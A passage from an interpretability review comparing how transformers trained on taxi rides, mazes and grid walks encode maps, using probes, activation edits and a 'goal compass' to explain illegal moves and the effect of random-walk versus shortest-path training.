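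That alone would settle little, since Vafa and colleagues had already read the position with 99% accuracy. The important evidence comes from edits that move the taxi. Suppose the destination D is one move north of intersection X and one move west of intersection T. The taxi is at X, so the model should output "north". Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction for X at layer 11 and added the direction for T:

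```
h' = h + α · u_T − β · u_X
```

If the model reads its position from these directions, it should now output "west". The edited model produced the right move for T in 93.0% of 200 test scenes, compared with 0% without the edit and 8.0% when the edit used the directions of random intersections. The layer and the strengths were chosen on these scenes, but the result held up across all 24,877 suitable scenes, where the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of intersections.

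The maze interventions lack the random-intersection control. As with the Othello edits, the success rate of the taxi edits can't be compared directly with Stan's 35%, because one correct move counts as success. Spies and colleagues changed the map and kept the route's endpoints, whereas Beckmann and colleagues changed the position but not the map, since the streets are stored in the weights and no single activation holds them.

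They tested for streets separately. They inserted the direction for an intersection into an otherwise averaged prompt, added a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. That direction belonged to the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. Probes trained to predict where each legal move leads were right in 89.2% of cases at intersections left out of training, and in 0.03% when the training targets were shuffled. This is good evidence that the model encodes the streets, though it is less direct than evidence from an edit that changes the route.

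Linear probes could read the taxi's position about as well as the averages, but moving the taxi by steering along a probe's direction worked in at most 59.0% of scenes. In the shortest-path model, a probe read the position much better than the averages did (92.3% against 53.9%) but steered worse (20.5% against 35.5%). The best direction for reading a fact was thus a poor one for changing it, which may be why steering with probes failed in earlier maze models. This is also a reason to try average differences on Stan, by comparing separators that close a given connection with separators that close others.

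The taxi model uses a second mechanism to choose among legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in the residual stream, which they call the goal compass, where the angle encodes the compass direction to the destination with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the angle to a chosen direction, the taxi travelled that way over the next 12 moves. When they removed the plane, the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but over 99% of the moves were still legal. Removing a random plane left the share at 94%. Jirpy's paths show the opposite failure, reaching the target but passing through walls. A network can evidently learn the direction to a goal and the layout of the passages separately, and either can fail without the other.

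### How a good map leads to illegal moves

The taxi model has 4,516 intersection directions, but most of their variation lies in 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. The average angle between each direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°. Because of this superposition, a strong signal for the true intersection also slightly activates many others. If the true signal is weak and other activity is high, a wrong intersection can have the strongest activation.

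The overlapping directions tend to belong to intersections with the same legal moves, so confusing them often does no harm. In the 3×3 maze, a model at 01 that wrongly represented its position as 21 would choose west or east, and both are legal at 01. But a model at 21 that represented its position as 01 might choose south and leave the grid. After a harmless error, the taxi model can recover because it computes its position partly from its own record of recent positions. When Beckmann and colleagues erased that record on rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of reading the position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

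The routes that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map had origins and destinations typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Some rides were still far from the goal after 60 moves, a situation that made up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the test. Of the rides that left the street network, 57.4% left it in this situation, where the true-position signal is weakest.

Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves into types and tried to repair each by clearing the unrelated activity in the position subspace:

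| Type of failure | Share of illegal moves | What happens inside | Illegal-move probability removed by clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | a wrong intersection with a similar direction is strongest | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | the true intersection is strongest, but others add their own moves | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | an unrelated intersection is strongest | 63% |
| Giving up | 16% | a signal to stop appears, along with high background activity | 74% |

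In the broader test, adding the true intersection's direction after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. When the taxi was forced off its route most of the time, the same change raised success from 63.1% to 71.9% and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691.

These repairs support the diagnosis that the model loses its place, but the last two gains are modest. More than a quarter of the forced detours still fail, and the compression score remains far from 1. An intersection's direction also largely determines which moves the model treats as legal, so supplying the right direction at each move supplies most of the information about which moves are legal. The resulting improvement shows that the position signal still works when it is strong, as Beckmann and colleagues claim, but it shows little about how well the model represents the streets.

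They also explain the low compression score. In the 146 pairs of rides they inspected, the closest intersection was always the correct one for both rides, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors arose later, in the continuations. When they moved the destination further away without changing the two rides, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The test therefore measures both how well the model handles long, unusual rides and whether it detects that two routes end in the same place.

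This does not make the original findings wrong. By the definition Vafa and colleagues use, a model has recovered the map only if it gives non-negligible probability to exactly the legal continuations, and the random-walk model does not. Their tests also predicted that it would cope badly with forced detours. But the findings do not establish the stronger claim that the map inside the model is incoherent, because routes also depend on the model's position and its choice of direction, and a fault in any of the three can spoil a route.

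A model can also complete more routes without having a more decodable map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained narrower but equally deep models on the random walks, for six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary next-token training, the narrower model completed 77.5% of rides with forced detours, while the larger one completed 63.1%. Beckmann and colleagues could read intersections equally well from both models, and could move the taxi more reliably in the larger one. The narrower model's advantage was that it lost its place about a third as often.

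### Random walks and shortest paths

The evidence that the other two taxi models have a map is much weaker. In the table, the first three rows come from Vafa and colleagues and the rest from Beckmann and colleagues.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid rides when 10% of moves are random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
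| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where moving the taxi usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Streets that probes recover at new intersections | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Median error when steering the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The conclusion that the two models trained on shortest paths lack a map largely holds, even though the original probe scored over 90% on both. They do have a working goal compass. A sense of direction and a memory of common routes may be enough to find the shortest path in 97% of cases, as the first model did, but not to recover from a few forced detours.

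Random walks add variety to the training data, so the difference isn't just one of quantity. They gave Vafa and colleagues' model fewer training tokens in all, about 4.7 billion compared with 8.4 billion for the noisy shortest paths. But a shortest path shows only the moves that lead efficiently to a destination, whereas a random walk eventually shows every exit from every intersection. The researchers found the same pattern in Othello, where the model trained on championship games failed to group openings that lead to the same board, and the model trained on random legal games grouped them well.

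A model can also learn legal moves before it forms a precise map. When Beckmann and colleagues followed a random-walk model through training, it had the complete set of legal moves right for 98% of intersections after 3,000 updates, but they could reliably decode only 21.8% of intersections. That second figure reached 99.6% by the end of training, after 300,000 updates.

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training in a smaller world. They trained GPT-2 small on 4×4 grids whose 16 nodes had new two-letter names in every sequence, so the model had to infer each layout from the prompt. The Foraging model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. Another model received a walk that visits every node once, followed by a start and a goal, and learned to output a shortest path. They made a third model by further training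 the second on shortest-path tasks with random walks as prompts.

In the Foraging model, a linear probe could read a node's coordinates from layer 8 onwards (R² = 0.93, where 1 is perfect), and the directions for the two axes were nearly perpendicular. To test what the model depends on, Baumgartner and colleagues set the activations at all earlier direction tokens, such as NORTH, to zero at the input of one layer at a time. They then had the model complete loops of 4 to 12 steps back to its starting node. It failed almost completely with zeroing in the early layers and succeeded every time with zeroing from layer 8 onwards. By layer 8, the information in the direction tokens had moved elsewhere.

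The shortest-path models, including the one trained further on random walks, recovered only gradually and depended on the direction tokens throughout all 12 layers. The further training did help that model generalise. The original shortest-path model solved every task of the kind it was trained on, but none when the prompt had a different length. The further-trained model solved over 97% with prompts of 10 to 50 steps, and 42.2% on 5×5 grids. The Foraging model had the easier task of choosing a valid next step, which it did 98.3% of the time on 5×5 grids.

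The contrast is suggestive, but the models differed in more than the walks they were trained on. The Foraging model was trained to predict every step of its sequence, while the shortest-path models were trained only on errors in the path, so their training did not reward predicting the walk. Jirpy was also trained only on path errors, however, and its map was clear enough to decode. The tests differed too, since the Foraging model completed loops and the others found shortest paths. Training a model on shortest-path data to predict the full sequence would help separate the effect of the data from that of the training objective.

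A model can form a map from its training data without being trained to build one. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines random walks that must reach a fixed endpoint after a set number of steps. The best possible prediction depends only on the walker's position relative to the endpoint and the time left. Transformers trained on these walks formed a decodable representation of the grid after attention. Recurrent networks predicted just as well without forming it as a separate stage, so equal performance doesn't imply the same internal organisation.

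Stan and Terry were also trained on shortest paths, yet they formed an editable map of connections. Their prompts help explain why. Each prompt describes a new maze in full, so the models can't memorise common routes as the taxi models could. Stan and Terry also don't have to work out their position from a series of moves, as Baumgartner and colleagues' models did.

Baumgartner and colleagues' test would be informative on Terry if it were applied to the separators instead of the direction tokens. Setting all separators to zero at the input of each layer in turn would show how far into the network later layers still depend on them. If performance recovered suddenly at some layer, that would suggest that Terry had gathered the map, or a finished route, at the last few tokens, as Jirpy seems to do at the path marker. A gradual recovery would suggest that Terry keeps using individual connections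 as it computes the path. Terry would then resemble the shortest-path models on this test, though the edits made to it would still show that it uses a map.
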